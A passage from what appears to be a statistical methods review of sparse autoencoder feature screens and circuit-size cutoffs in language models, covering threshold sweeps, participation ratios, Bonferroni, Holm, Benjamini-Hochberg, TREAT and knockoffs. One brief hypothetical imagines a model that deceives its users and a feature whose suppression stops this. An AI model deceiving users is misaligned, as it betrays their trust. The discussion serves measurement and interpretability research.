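Before running the sweep, Sarkar and Deka specified that growth should stay below tenfold at four or more of the five thresholds. It did so at three, and they report the test as failed. They argue that signal and noise can no longer be separated at the two loosest thresholds, and that the result holds from the set value upwards. This is plausible, and the example screen would lead one to expect it. But at the loosest threshold, the number of features that "matter" grows faster than the number that fire, which is the opposite of the main conclusion. Readers who think that many small influences add up would want an explanation for this.

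An appendix reports a second sweep in which growth stays between 4.0-fold and 4.7-fold. The two sweeps are hard to reconcile. The appendix text says the thresholds ranged from a quarter of the set value to four times it, and at a quarter one would expect growth near the 12.3-fold that the first sweep found at 0.3. But a figure caption gives a range from the set value to 64 times stricter. If the caption is right, the second sweep did not include the looser thresholds, where the first sweep failed.

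The paper again reports 328 features above the threshold for both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which has about three and a half times as many parameters. The counts match because the researchers set the threshold separately at each model's 98th percentile, and 2% of 16,384 features is always 328. They acknowledge this and offer a better test, which is to apply the larger model's threshold to the smaller model's scores. That gives 336 features, which is real agreement because the count could have been different.

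Another comparison in the paper has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. Of the features that fire, 97.95% fall below the threshold in Gemma-2-2B and 97.86% in Llama-3.1-8B. These shares are close, even though the models come from different companies, because the percentile rule always puts 2% of the dictionary above the threshold. The share below it therefore depends only on how many features fire, and nearly all of them do in both dictionaries (97.5% in Gemma and 93.5% in Llama). The 2% rule and these two firing rates are enough to reproduce both shares to the second decimal.

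Fixing the percentile doesn't make scores comparable across layers either. Across eight layers of Gemma-2-2B, the score needed to reach the top 2% fell 20-fold, from 0.000227 in layer 1 to 0.0000113 in layer 23. Sarkar and Deka warn that a single absolute threshold would miscount features across layers, but a percentile cutoff hides the fall completely, because it selects 328 features in every layer. No cutoff can show whether late features really have less influence or the gradient merely has a different scale in those layers, because that depends on how the score relates to influence.

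The paper also checks its screen against earlier work, which had identified 56 features that a small model, Pythia-70m, uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. The top 1% of scores contained 24 of them, the top 2% contained 43 and the top 5% contained 55. But the top 5% included 1,639 features in total, so about 97% of them were not among the 56. At the top 8%, the threshold was zero, so all 32,768 features passed.

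### Circuit size under adversarial training

The threshold can also decide which of two models looks simpler. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same text, one normally and one with adversarial training, which uses inputs that an attacker has slightly altered to cause errors so that the model learns to resist them. Elimadi then tested which copy has the smaller circuit for a simple task, completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

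The measure of a circuit is its faithfulness. Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections in the model by estimated importance, kept the top k as they were, and replaced the rest with their values from a prompt in which the names were swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the model's normal preference for the right name that survives, with 0 for a fully replaced model and 1 for an intact one. The size of the circuit is the smallest k that reaches a target:

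| Faithfulness target | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 connections | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At the 70% cutoff the standard model has the smaller circuit, at 80% and 85% the two circuits are the same size, and at 95% the adversarially trained model's circuit is one-eighth the size of the standard model's. Elimadi considers anything below 85% too incomplete to be a circuit, and so bases the conclusion on the higher cutoffs. The adversarially trained model's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in three other adversarially trained models that passed the study's checks and in a pair trained on a different collection of text.

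The standard model's circuit size jumps because its faithfulness barely rises as connections are added, from 0.87 with 1,000 to 0.90 with 4,000 and 0.91 with 8,000. Raising the target by 0.03, from 0.87 to 0.90, therefore quadruples the circuit. Measured faithfulness also fluctuates by more than that. The adversarially trained model reaches 0.97 with 2,000 connections, drops to 0.92 with 4,000 and recovers to 0.98 with 8,000. If a circuit had to reach 95% and stay there as it grew, this model's circuit size would be 8,000 instead of 2,000, and its eightfold advantage would shrink to twofold. Its fourfold advantage at 90% would remain. Elimadi used one set of 200 prompts, one run per model and no confidence intervals, and tested sizes that roughly double at each step. The evidence that the adversarially trained model needs fewer connections at high faithfulness is therefore stronger than the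 evidence for any particular ratio.

The same study applies a cumulative-share cutoff to SAE features. To cover 50% of the total attribution, the standard model needs 48 features and the adversarially trained one needs 43. To cover 90%, they need 343 and 276, six to seven times as many. The adversarially trained model needs fewer features at every share, but it also has fewer active features to start with, 1,196 against 1,612. At the 90% cutoff, it needs a slightly larger proportion of its active features, 23.1% against 21.3%. Elimadi argues for the raw count because it determines how many features someone has to inspect. The proportion would be better for a claim about how evenly attribution is spread.

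### Conclusions that survive a change of cutoff

Some findings hardly depend on the cutoff. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably a feature activates on text similar to its known examples. A language model wrote ten such passages for each feature, and the feature's sensitivity was the share that activated it. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

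Tian and colleagues used a filter as the cutoff, keeping a feature only if it still fired on at least 90% of its own examples after they had shortened them. This removed 51% of features from the smaller dictionaries and 79% from the largest, an imbalance that can create a false trend. However, the decline also appeared with every other filter setting they tried, remained after they reweighted the features by how often they fire, and showed up in seven types of SAE. The features removed by the filter probably also fire less reliably on new text. If so, removing more of them from the large dictionaries made the decline look smaller than it is.

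The claim by Tian and colleagues is less sensitive to the cutoff because it concerns a direction and is based on an average over many features. An average changes gradually when a few features enter or leave, whereas a count in the steep part of the curve can double. A claim of the form "more in A than in B" can hold at every cutoff even when no single count is reliable. *Language Arithmetics* shows that it can also fail, so such a claim has to be checked at different cutoffs.

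Passing several cutoffs is no stronger evidence for a feature than passing the strictest of them, because any feature that passes at 15 points must also pass at 5 and 10. Parekh (2026) makes this point about circuits in *CIRCUS*. When each list contains the next, the features common to all of them are the strictest list. To avoid this, Parekh uses one threshold for the components of a circuit and another for the connections between them, and loosens one while tightening the other. On average, any two of the resulting circuits shared about a third of their combined connections. The connections common to all of them formed a circuit about 40 times smaller than the union of the circuits.

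Overlap also complicates the sweep in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), which selects the top 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10% of a model's units and checks whether their profiles across tasks stay correlated. Some agreement between neighbouring cutoffs such as 3% and 5% is automatic because most of the units are the same, so a high correlation is more reassuring between the extremes, 0.5% and 10%.

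Even Parekh's circuits all come from a single set of scores, so they all share any noise in those scores. A feature with no real effect that scores 16 points by luck will pass every cutoff up to 16, and only new runs can show that the score was luck. A robustness check therefore needs to vary the data as well as the cutoff. The range of cutoffs should be fixed in advance and include loose ones, as in the main sweep by Sarkar and Deka.

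### Summaries without a cutoff

One way to avoid the problem is to report a measure that doesn't require a cutoff. The *MIB* benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) measures a circuit's faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and takes the area under the curve so that comparisons between methods don't depend on the threshold.

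The area depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Elimadi calculated it with the number of connections on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as going from 8,000 to 16,000. This gave 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one. On an ordinary scale, which Mueller and colleagues use, the same faithfulness values give about 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the adversarially trained one. The logarithmic scale gives most of the weight to tiny circuits that don't work, and the ordinary scale gives most of it to circuits that include most of the model. Neither scale is wrong, but the ranking of the two models depends on which one is used.

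The participation ratio is another cutoff-free summary, which replaces the count itself. For effects s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, all taken as positive, it is

(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …)² / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

If D features have equal effects and all others have none, the ratio is exactly D. Adding one more feature with a tiny effect barely changes the ratio but raises a strict count by one. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) calls the ratio a soft count for this reason, and applies it to eigenvalues, which measure how much a set of activations varies along each of its main directions.

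The participation ratio of the true effects in the example screen is 242, a fair summary of 320 features of which 20 are much stronger than the rest. For the effects estimated at 400 runs per arm, the ratio is about 6,240. A screen of 10,000 null features would give about 6,370, so the estimated ratio reflects little except the size of the dictionary. Raising the runs to 3,200 per arm lowers it only to about 4,990, because thousands of small chance effects still dominate the sum. A 5-point cutoff works far better on the same data.

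Noise in a screen therefore pushes the ratio up, so a low value is more informative than a high one. Sarkar and Deka found a participation ratio of about 280 that stayed flat as the dictionary grew 64-fold. If noise like that in the example screen had dominated their scores, the ratio would have grown with the dictionary. The flat ratio supports their view that a small set of features carries most of the influence, and it doesn't depend on the threshold that caused trouble in their sweep. But the ratio gives little weight to small scores, so it can't settle what happens at loose cutoffs.

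Participation ratios are comparable only when they are measured with equal noise. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the same upward bias in activations averaged over a limited number of contexts, where the noise variance differed by a factor of 700 between training runs. The remedy is to split the contexts into two halves and multiply values from one half by values from the other. Independent noise then averages to zero, whereas squared noise has a positive average. Chun and colleagues use two independent trials in the same way.

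A feature screen could correct the denominator in this way by splitting each feature's runs. The numerator is harder to correct because it sums absolute values, which stay positive however the runs are divided. Squaring the effects first would avoid absolute values, but it would measure a different quantity. In the example, the participation ratio of the squared true effects is 79, because squaring gives the 20 strong features much more weight.

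## Which kind of error should be controlled, and how?

A team can decide how many false positives it will tolerate and calculate the cutoff from that, instead of choosing a cutoff in percentage points. For a single experiment, the usual limit is a p-value of 0.05. In the example screen, this corresponds to a change of 6.9 points. About 565 features would show a change of at least that size, and 484 of them would be null. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that editing features does not by itself solve this problem. Solving it requires a multiple-testing correction, which makes the limit on each p-value stricter to account for the number of tests.

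### Two error rates

Let R be the number of features that a screen calls effective and V the number of those that are null. The two most common error rates are

family-wise error rate = P(V ≥ 1)

false discovery rate = E(V/R), where V/R counts as 0 if R is 0

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average share of false positives among the features on the list. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) introduced the FDR as a target in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* because they thought the family-wise rate was often stricter than researchers needed. If every feature is null, the two rates are equal, since every feature on the list is then a false positive. Otherwise the FDR is the same or lower, so a method that limits the family-wise rate also limits the FDR.

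The choice depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose a company screens 10,000 features, picks one, and announces that suppressing it stops its model from deceiving users. If that feature has no effect, the whole claim is wrong. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, describe the same situation in medicine, where researchers should control the family-wise rate if they will recommend one of several treatments based on the current experiment alone.

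False positives do less harm when a team plans to retest every feature on its list, because two false leads out of twenty would only waste some compute. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of screening many chemicals for drug candidates, where the aim is to find as many as possible without burdening the next phase with false ones. For this kind of search, Benjamini and Yekutieli accept an FDR target above the conventional 5%.

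### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerated error rate α by the number of tests m, and a feature counts as effective if its p-value is at most α/m. This keeps the probability of any false positive at or below α, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. With m₀ null features, that sum is m₀ × α/m, which is at most α. The tests don't need to be independent.

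For 10,000 features and α = 0.05, the limit on each p-value is 0.000005, which corresponds to 4.56 standard errors, or 16.1 points in the example screen. A strong feature has a true effect of 15 points, so it passes only if its estimate is more than a point too high by chance. This happens 37% of the time, and the screen finds between 7 and 8 features on average, with a 5% risk that at least one of them is a null. The team would need about 650 runs per arm instead of 400 to find 80% of the strong features, and about 9,100 to find 80% of the 4-point features.

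Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on Bonferroni at no cost in assumptions:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Call the features before it effective.

By the Bonferroni argument, there is a probability of at least 1 − α that every null feature has a p-value above α/m₀. If so, when the procedure reaches the first null feature, it has passed at most m − m₀ others, and the limit is at most α/m₀. That feature fails and the procedure stops, so no null feature passes.

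Holm argued that his method should always replace Bonferroni's. In his example of ten tests, four hypotheses are null, four have very large effects and two have moderate ones. Bonferroni's method finds both moderate effects 44% of the time, and Holm's finds both 57% of the time. But Holm also noted that the gain is small when nearly all the hypotheses are null, and in a feature screen one would expect nearly all of them to be. After seven successes in the example screen, the limit has risen only from 0.000005 to 0.0000050035, and no feature's p-value is likely to fall between the two.

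### Benjamini-Hochberg

The standard method for limiting the FDR is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, or BH. For a target rate q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Call the first k features effective, including any that missed their own limit along the way.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied their procedure (BH) to a trial that compared two treatments for heart attacks on 15 outcomes. The five smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201. At the 5% level, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05/15 = 0.0033, so three outcomes are significant. Under BH the fourth is significant too, because 0.0095 is below 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133. The fourth outcome was mortality, which the trial's published conclusion had relied on.

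In this example, the 5% applies to the four outcomes as a group, so it gives less reassurance about mortality, which has the weakest evidence of the four. The family-wise rate fits better for someone who cares only about mortality, because they are relying on a single claim.

BH works by estimating the share of false positives at every possible limit. If a screen accepts all p-values up to t, it should expect at most m × t false positives. It can also count how many features it has accepted, R(t). The estimated false share is therefore

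m × t / R(t)

The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure picks the loosest cutoff at which the estimated share of false positives among the features that pass is no more than q. In the example screen with q = 10%, the cutoff is typically 13.3 points. A null feature passes this with probability 0.00017, so 10,000 null features would yield 1.7 false positives on average. About 17 features pass, so the estimated share is 10%.

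There is an obvious worry here, because the procedure chooses the limit after looking at the data. Benjamini and Yekutieli give a derivation that answers it for independent tests. Take one null feature and hold the results of all the others fixed. Those results determine how long the list will be if this feature gets onto it. Call that length k. The feature gets on if its p-value is at most kq/m, and for a null feature the probability of this is kq/m. Once on the list, it makes up 1/k of it. Its average contribution to the false share is therefore

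kq/m × 1/k = q/m

The k cancels, so it doesn't matter that the data determined the length of the list. Adding up the contributions of the m₀ null features gives an FDR of m₀q/m. In the example this is 9.7%, slightly below the 10% target because 320 of the 10,000 features have real effects.

The result is an average over many hypothetical screens, so individual screens can vary. With the cutoff held at 13.3 points, about one in five would have no false positives and about one in twelve would have four or more.

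Benjamini and Yekutieli also proved that BH still controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher result for any null feature must never make high results for the other features less likely. Comparing many treatments with one shared control meets this condition if the tests are one-sided, as in a screen that compares every feature with a single measurement of the unedited rate and tests only for increases. The paper leaves open how widely the guarantee extends to two-sided tests.

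For any other kind of dependence there is a fallback, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. It runs BH with q divided by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

For 10,000 features this sum is 9.8, so a team that wants an FDR of 10% has to run BH at about 1%.

### What each procedure finds in the example screen

At 400 runs per arm, the expected results are:

| Procedure | Equivalent cutoff | Strong features (of 20) | Weak features (of 300) | Null features (of 9,680) | Total |
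|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, p ≤ 0.05 | 6.9 points | 19.8 | 61 | 484 | 565 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% | 13.3 points | 13.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 17 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 5% | 14.1 points | 12.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 13 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli, 10% | 15.7 points | 8.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 16.1 points | 7.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 7.5 |

(The cutoffs for the Benjamini-Hochberg and Benjamini-Yekutieli rows are typical values, since they vary a little from one repetition of the screen to the next.)

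BH at 10% finds nearly twice as many strong features as Bonferroni, with fewer than two false positives, so it is the better choice for a list of leads. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version loses most of that gain and is worth using only if dependence between tests is a real concern.

None of the corrections recovers the weak features. At 400 runs per arm, a 4-point effect is just over one standard error, and no cutoff can separate it from 9,680 nulls. More runs can recover many of the weak features. At 3,200 per arm, BH at 10% returns about 203 features: all 20 strong ones, 163 weak ones and about 20 nulls. Bonferroni returns 46. The BH cutoff drops from 13.3 points to 3.9 because the standard error is smaller and because BH's p-value threshold loosens as more real features pass.

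A strict correction can also hide real effects. This matters when a developer reports that no feature in its screen raises the rate of some dangerous behaviour. The dangerous mistake is then a missed effect, and both error rates limit only false positives. If one feature in the screen raised the rate by 15 points, Bonferroni would miss it 63% of the time. Such a claim needs a statement of power, such as the smallest effect that the screen would have found 95% of the time.

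### P-values that cannot get small enough

Every correction assumes that a strong effect can produce a very small p-value. With few prompts this may be impossible, however strong the effect is.

In the exact version of McNemar's test, also known as the sign test, the smallest possible two-sided p-value with n changed prompts is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which occurs when all n change in the same direction. This is 0.0000076 for 18 changed prompts, which fails the Bonferroni limit for 10,000 features, and 0.0000038 for 19, which passes. A feature therefore needs at least 19 changed prompts, and if it has exactly 19, they must all change in the same direction. Nineteen changed prompts are an effect of 4.75 percentage points in a screen with 400 prompts and 38 points in a screen with 50, and no feature could pass in a screen with only 18.

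BH's cutoff is looser once other features have passed. The 17th feature on a list needs a p-value of at most 0.00017, which requires 14 changed prompts.

The screen by Vetter and colleagues used 8 questions. A claim about questions in general would require counting each question once, and a sign test that does so can't give a p-value below 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.0078. That p-value would be significant after a Bonferroni correction at 0.05 only if the screen tested at most six features. More answers per question wouldn't lower that minimum.

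Permutation tests have a similar floor. For one feature, the researcher pools the 800 runs, shuffles the labels "edited" and "unedited", recalculates the effect and repeats this w times. If b of the shuffles give an effect at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

(b + 1)/(w + 1)

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out the conditions under which this formula is exact. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(w + 1), which occurs when no shuffle matches the real effect, so reaching 0.000005 takes 199,999 shuffles per feature. The whole screen needs about two billion shuffles, but they reuse stored results and need no new model runs.

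Many software packages report b/w instead, which can be exactly zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that most published permutation p-values are too small by about 1/w, and that zeros are a particular concern when they go into a multiple-testing correction. In the example screen, with 1,000 shuffles per feature, about 10 of the 9,680 null features will beat every shuffle by luck. If their p-values are reported as zero, these features pass any correction. The right formula gives them p-values of 0.001, and none passes Bonferroni. They would pass BH at 10% only if at least 100 features tied at that minimum.

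### Significance and size

A small p-value is evidence that an effect isn't zero. It is not evidence that the effect is large, since with enough runs even a tenth of a point becomes significant. A team that wants features with an effect of, say, more than 5 points has three options:

- It can ignore size and take everything that passes BH.
- It can take everything that passes BH and then drop the features whose estimated effect is below 5 points.
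- It can test a different null hypothesis, that the true effect is no larger than 5 points, and apply BH to those p-values.

Genomics researchers had this debate about fold change, the ratio of a gene's activity in two conditions. *Testing significance relative to a fold-change threshold is a TREAT* (McCarthy and Smyth, 2009) reports that the earliest studies used a cutoff, typically a twofold change, and did not account for noise. Researchers then turned to significance tests, which also selected genes with tiny changes. Many came to require both, for example an adjusted p-value below 0.05 and a change of at least 1.5-fold.

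McCarthy and Smyth objected that the double rule was ad hoc. An estimate above the cutoff gives no assurance that the true change is above it. Their alternative, TREAT, puts the minimum effect into the null hypothesis. When the standard error is well known, as it is with 400 runs per arm, their p-value for an estimate x and a minimum effect τ becomes

p = 1 − Φ((|x| − τ)/SE) + 1 − Φ((|x| + τ)/SE)

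The formula assumes the least favourable case, a true effect of exactly τ. In the example screen, an estimate of 13.3 points has a p-value of 0.00017 against "no effect" and 0.009 against "no more than 5 points".

With BH at 10%, the three rules give:

| Rule | 400 runs per arm | 3,200 runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Significance alone | 17 features: 14 strong, 1 weak, 2 null | 203 features: 20 strong, 163 weak, 20 null |
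| Significance, then an estimate of at least 5 points | The same 17 | 84 features: 20 strong, 63 weak, 1 null |
| Test against a 5-point minimum | About 2, both strong | 20 features, all strong |

At 3,200 runs, the second rule does well at keeping null features off its list, but three quarters of the features it lists fall short of the 5-point effect the team wanted. The third rule returns exactly the 20 features that exceed 5 points. However, it finds almost nothing at 400 runs (middle column), and it needs nearly 1,000 runs per arm to find 80% of the strong features.

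Ebrahimpoor and Goeman (2021), in *Inflated false discovery rate due to volcano plots*, showed that adding a fold-change filter to a list with a controlled FDR can raise the FDR. McCarthy and Smyth had assumed that the filter must lower it, and asked only by how much. BH controls the FDR of the whole list, but not of a subset selected from it. A filter on estimated effect size favours features with large true effects, but it also favours features with noisy estimates, many of which are null.

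The filter can't do this kind of harm in the example screen, where every feature has nearly the same standard error, but it can in a paired screen. Suppose the team runs the same 400 prompts with and without each edit. Half of the null features change the outcome on 10% of prompts, and the other half on 50%. Weak features change it on 10% and strong ones on 20%. BH at 10% returns about 94 features, 9 of them null. The team then keeps only those with an estimate of at least 10 points. This removes practically all the weak features and the nulls in the 10% group, since their estimates are precise and small. The selected nulls in the 50% group all stay, because they needed an estimate of nearly 12 points to be significant. The filtered list has 24 features, and 19% of them are null, nearly twice the 10% rate the team thought it had guaranteed.

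Ebrahimpoor and Goeman found the same thing in gene-activity data from healthy children and children with a Shigella infection. They repeatedly drew six children from each group, ran the usual analysis, and checked the results against the remaining 37 children. They also shuffled the data of the genes that showed no difference in those 37, so that these genes were certain to be null. In one draw, 546 genes passed BH and 420 of them also passed the fold-change filter. Of those 420, 17% were false positives, compared with a nominal rate of 4.5%. Across 1,000 draws, the significant gene with the largest estimated effect was a false positive 16% of the time. This is worrying for feature screens, where the largest effect tends to get the most attention.

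How often this happens depends on whether null features are noisier than real ones. Ebrahimpoor and Goeman say they don't know how common that is in genomics, and nobody would know for a new feature screen without checking. Genomics researchers currently treat the risk as real. *From reads to genes to pathways*, the guide to the widely used edgeR software, describes a comparison with more than 5,000 significant genes, where further selection was clearly necessary. It advises against combining the two cutoffs because the combination fails to control the FDR, and recommends a version of TREAT.

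This guarantee is a stronger reason to use TREAT than any improvement in ranking. McCarthy and Smyth compared six rules on simulated data for 15,000 genes, using a score that equals 1 when every gene above the threshold ranks ahead of every gene below it. TREAT scored 0.9970, and ranking genes by their estimated fold change scored 0.9967. A team that only wants to know which features to look at first would lose little by sorting on estimated effect, but it needs TREAT if it wants to say how many features have effects above a given size.

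Two other approaches avoid fixing the filter in advance. Ebrahimpoor and Goeman recommend a method that puts an upper bound on the false share of any subset, however the researcher chose it. Because it has to cover any choice of subset, the bound can be loose. For the 420 genes above, the method's central estimate of the false share was 12%, but its upper bound was 76%. *Topconfects*, a software package for gene studies, runs the TREAT test at every possible minimum effect and scores each gene by the largest minimum at which it still makes the list. In the example screen with 3,200 runs per arm, a feature with a measured effect of 15 points, in the middle of the strong group, would score about 10.4 points. These scores rank features in units of effect size and already allow for noise and the number of tests.

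### Multiple testing on a feature dictionary

Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, applies this kind of correction to SAE features on a large scale. The aim is to help social scientists find patterns in text without deciding beforehand what to look for. Carlson runs each text through Gemma 2 2B with an SAE attached and records whether each feature fired anywhere in the text. Carlson then tests each feature separately, for example to see whether it fires more often in one group of texts than in another.

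Carlson controls the k-family-wise error rate, the probability of k or more false positives, rather than the FDR. With k = 1 this is the usual family-wise rate, but the main results use a larger k, which permits longer lists. Carlson avoids BH because features in a dictionary depend on each other in complicated ways, so its conditions may not hold, and corrections for the worst possible dependence lose too much power. The method estimates the dependence from the data. It gives each text a random weight, recalculates all the test statistics as they would look if no feature had an effect, and records the k-th largest. It repeats this 10,000 times and sets the cutoff at the value that the k-th largest statistic exceeds in only 5% of repetitions.

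The first application uses an experiment in which 1,033 people explained why someone might have joined a campaign against defunding the police. Some were told that this person read an article on the subject before joining, and others that they read it afterwards. With k = 1, two of the 12,005 features differed between the groups, and both respond to mentions of articles. With k = 5, 11 features differed, including one for prestigious sources and one for words that express uncertainty.

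For the longer list, the method keeps the probability of five or more false positives below 5%. This guarantee is much weaker than an FDR of 5%, since four of the 11 features could be false positives without violating it. The simpler methods give results close to Carlson's on these data. Judging by the published test statistics, Bonferroni would find the same two features, and BH at 10% would accept at least eight of the 11.

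In the second application, on 503 answers about the causes of inflation, Carlson reports 818 discoveries among 3,915 features. The null hypothesis was that a feature never fires in answers of this kind, and a single answer in which it fires contradicts that. The count therefore mostly reflects which features fire often enough for the test to detect. Carlson's table of the largest discoveries is more informative. It lists only the 11 features whose firing rates have a lower confidence bound above 20% after adjustment for multiple testing, which amounts to a minimum-effect test.

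Both applications use the features to measure text, without editing the model. Correcting for multiple tests on activations doesn't show what editing a feature would do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features by applying BH to a measure of how activations vary with the model's output, and then edited them. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed this, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards for its contrast, but across four models, predictions based on the association between a feature and the output got the direction of an ablation's effect right in only 17 to 35% of the cases where ablation had an effect. Predictions from the model's gradient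 were right in 91 to 97%.

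## What if the tests are not independent, or the runs stop early?

No two features in the example screen share any runs, so its 10,000 tests are independent. To save work, real teams usually measure the unedited rate once, reuse the same prompts for all features, and look at the results while the screen is still running. When features share runs, one chance error can push thousands of them over the cutoff together. Stopping early because the results look good raises the average number of false positives.

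### Why feature tests move together

Two tests are dependent if the same chance event affects both estimates. Tests of similar features can still be independent. Two features may respond to the same concept and have the same true effect, but if we test each with fresh prompts and random draws, the errors in their estimates are unrelated.

When features are tested on the same prompts and seeds, the errors in their tests are correlated. Some prompts are close calls, where almost any disturbance changes the outcome. Features that fire together disturb the model at the same tokens, so editing them tends to change the same close calls. The dependence is strongest when an SAE has split one concept into several features with similar directions, because editing any of them is nearly the same experiment.

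Suppose the 9,680 null features in the example screen came in 968 groups of ten, and the ten features in a group always produced the same estimate. At a cutoff of 13.3 points, which is typical for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) at a 10% target, screens would still average 1.6 false positives. But 85% of screens would have none, compared with about 20% when the tests are independent, and the other 15% would have at least ten. Ten false positives from one group would also look convincing, because they would share a topic and seem to confirm one another.

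### A baseline measured once

A single baseline of 400 runs has a standard error of 2.5 points, and every estimate in the screen inherits its error. If the true rate is 50% and the baseline happens to come out at 45%, the estimates for null features centre on +5 points instead of zero. About half of them then pass a 5-point cutoff:

| Error in the shared baseline | Chance of an error at least this large | Null features passing 5 points | Null features passing 10 points |
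|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 440 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 points | 32% | 1,549 | 13 |
| 5 points | 5% | 4,840 | 220 |

The average number of false positives at 5 points is still 1,523, but half of all screens would have fewer than about 930, and a few would have several thousand.

BH does not correct for a baseline that is off by chance. If the baseline is 5 points too low, BH at 10% selects about 109 features, of which 43 are null, so the false share is 39% instead of the 10% target.

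The error is at least easy to notice. If most features are null, the median of all 10,000 estimates should be close to zero, and here it would be about 5 points. If the shift is an error, subtracting the median would remove most of it. But the shift could also be real, because any edit might disturb the model enough to move the rate a little. A larger baseline sample would distinguish the two.

One baseline can serve every feature, so extra baseline runs add little to the total. With 40,000 baseline runs, the baseline's standard error falls to 0.25 points, and the whole screen takes 4.04 million runs instead of eight million. The standard error of each effect drops from 3.5 to 2.5 points, since nearly all the remaining noise comes from the edited runs. BH at 10% would find practically all 20 strong features instead of 14. The separate baselines in the example screen make the arithmetic simple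 but waste half the runs. For a fixed total number of runs, the standard error is smallest when the baseline gets √m times as many runs as each of the m features, which is 100 times as many for 10,000 features.

Pairing also helps, though it doesn't remove the shared error. Suppose 320 of the 400 prompts always give the same outcome, and each of the other 80 has a 50-50 chance of showing the behaviour in any run. Only those 80 contribute to the baseline's error, so its standard error is 1.1 points instead of 2.5. If only 32 of the 80 show the behaviour in the baseline run, about 40 will show it under a typical null edit, and thousands of null features will appear to raise the rate by about 2 points. Running the baseline several times on each prompt and averaging the outcomes also reduces this error.

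### Resampling all features together

A team that can't avoid dependence can measure it. The usual way is to resample prompts, using the same draw for every feature:

1. Store the outcome of every prompt, without an edit and with each of the 10,000 edits.
2. Draw 400 prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Recalculate all 10,000 effects on this draw, and subtract each feature's original estimate. The remainders show how far the estimates move by chance.
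4. Record the largest remainder, measured in standard errors.
5. Repeat thousands of times, and set the cutoff at the value that the largest remainder exceeds in 5% of the draws.

Because each draw includes the baseline, a shared error moves all the features together in the resampled data, as it does in the real screen. Drawing separate prompts for each feature would remove this correlation. Carlson's method for text features uses the same idea, but it gives texts random weights instead of redrawing prompts.

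The resulting cutoff limits the family-wise error rate, as Bonferroni does, but it can be lower when the tests are dependent. If all 10,000 features came in groups of ten duplicates, there would be only 1,000 distinct tests. The cutoff would fall from 16.1 points to about 14.3, and the screen would find 11 or 12 of the strong features instead of 7. With independent features, the two cutoffs would be nearly the same. Resampling makes the cutoff strict enough that an unlucky baseline rarely causes a false positive, but it can't correct the baseline itself.

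### Knockoffs

Another approach builds a control for each feature that has the same correlations as the feature itself. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature's activity. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (November 2025) used knockoffs to find features that track the sentiment of a sentence. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each with a positive or negative label, and the model was Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. The procedure has five steps:

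1. Generate one copy of each feature without looking at the labels. The copies must have the same correlations with each other and with the other features as the originals do. Swapping any feature with its copy should leave the overall pattern of activity statistically unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the originals and all the copies together. Enkhbayar used a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
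3. For each feature, calculate W, the absolute weight of the original minus the absolute weight of its copy.
4. For a feature that adds nothing to the prediction, original and copy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have W at or above t.
5. Choose the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

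and select every feature with W ≥ t. This is the knockoff+ threshold, and it keeps the FDR at or below q even when the features are correlated.

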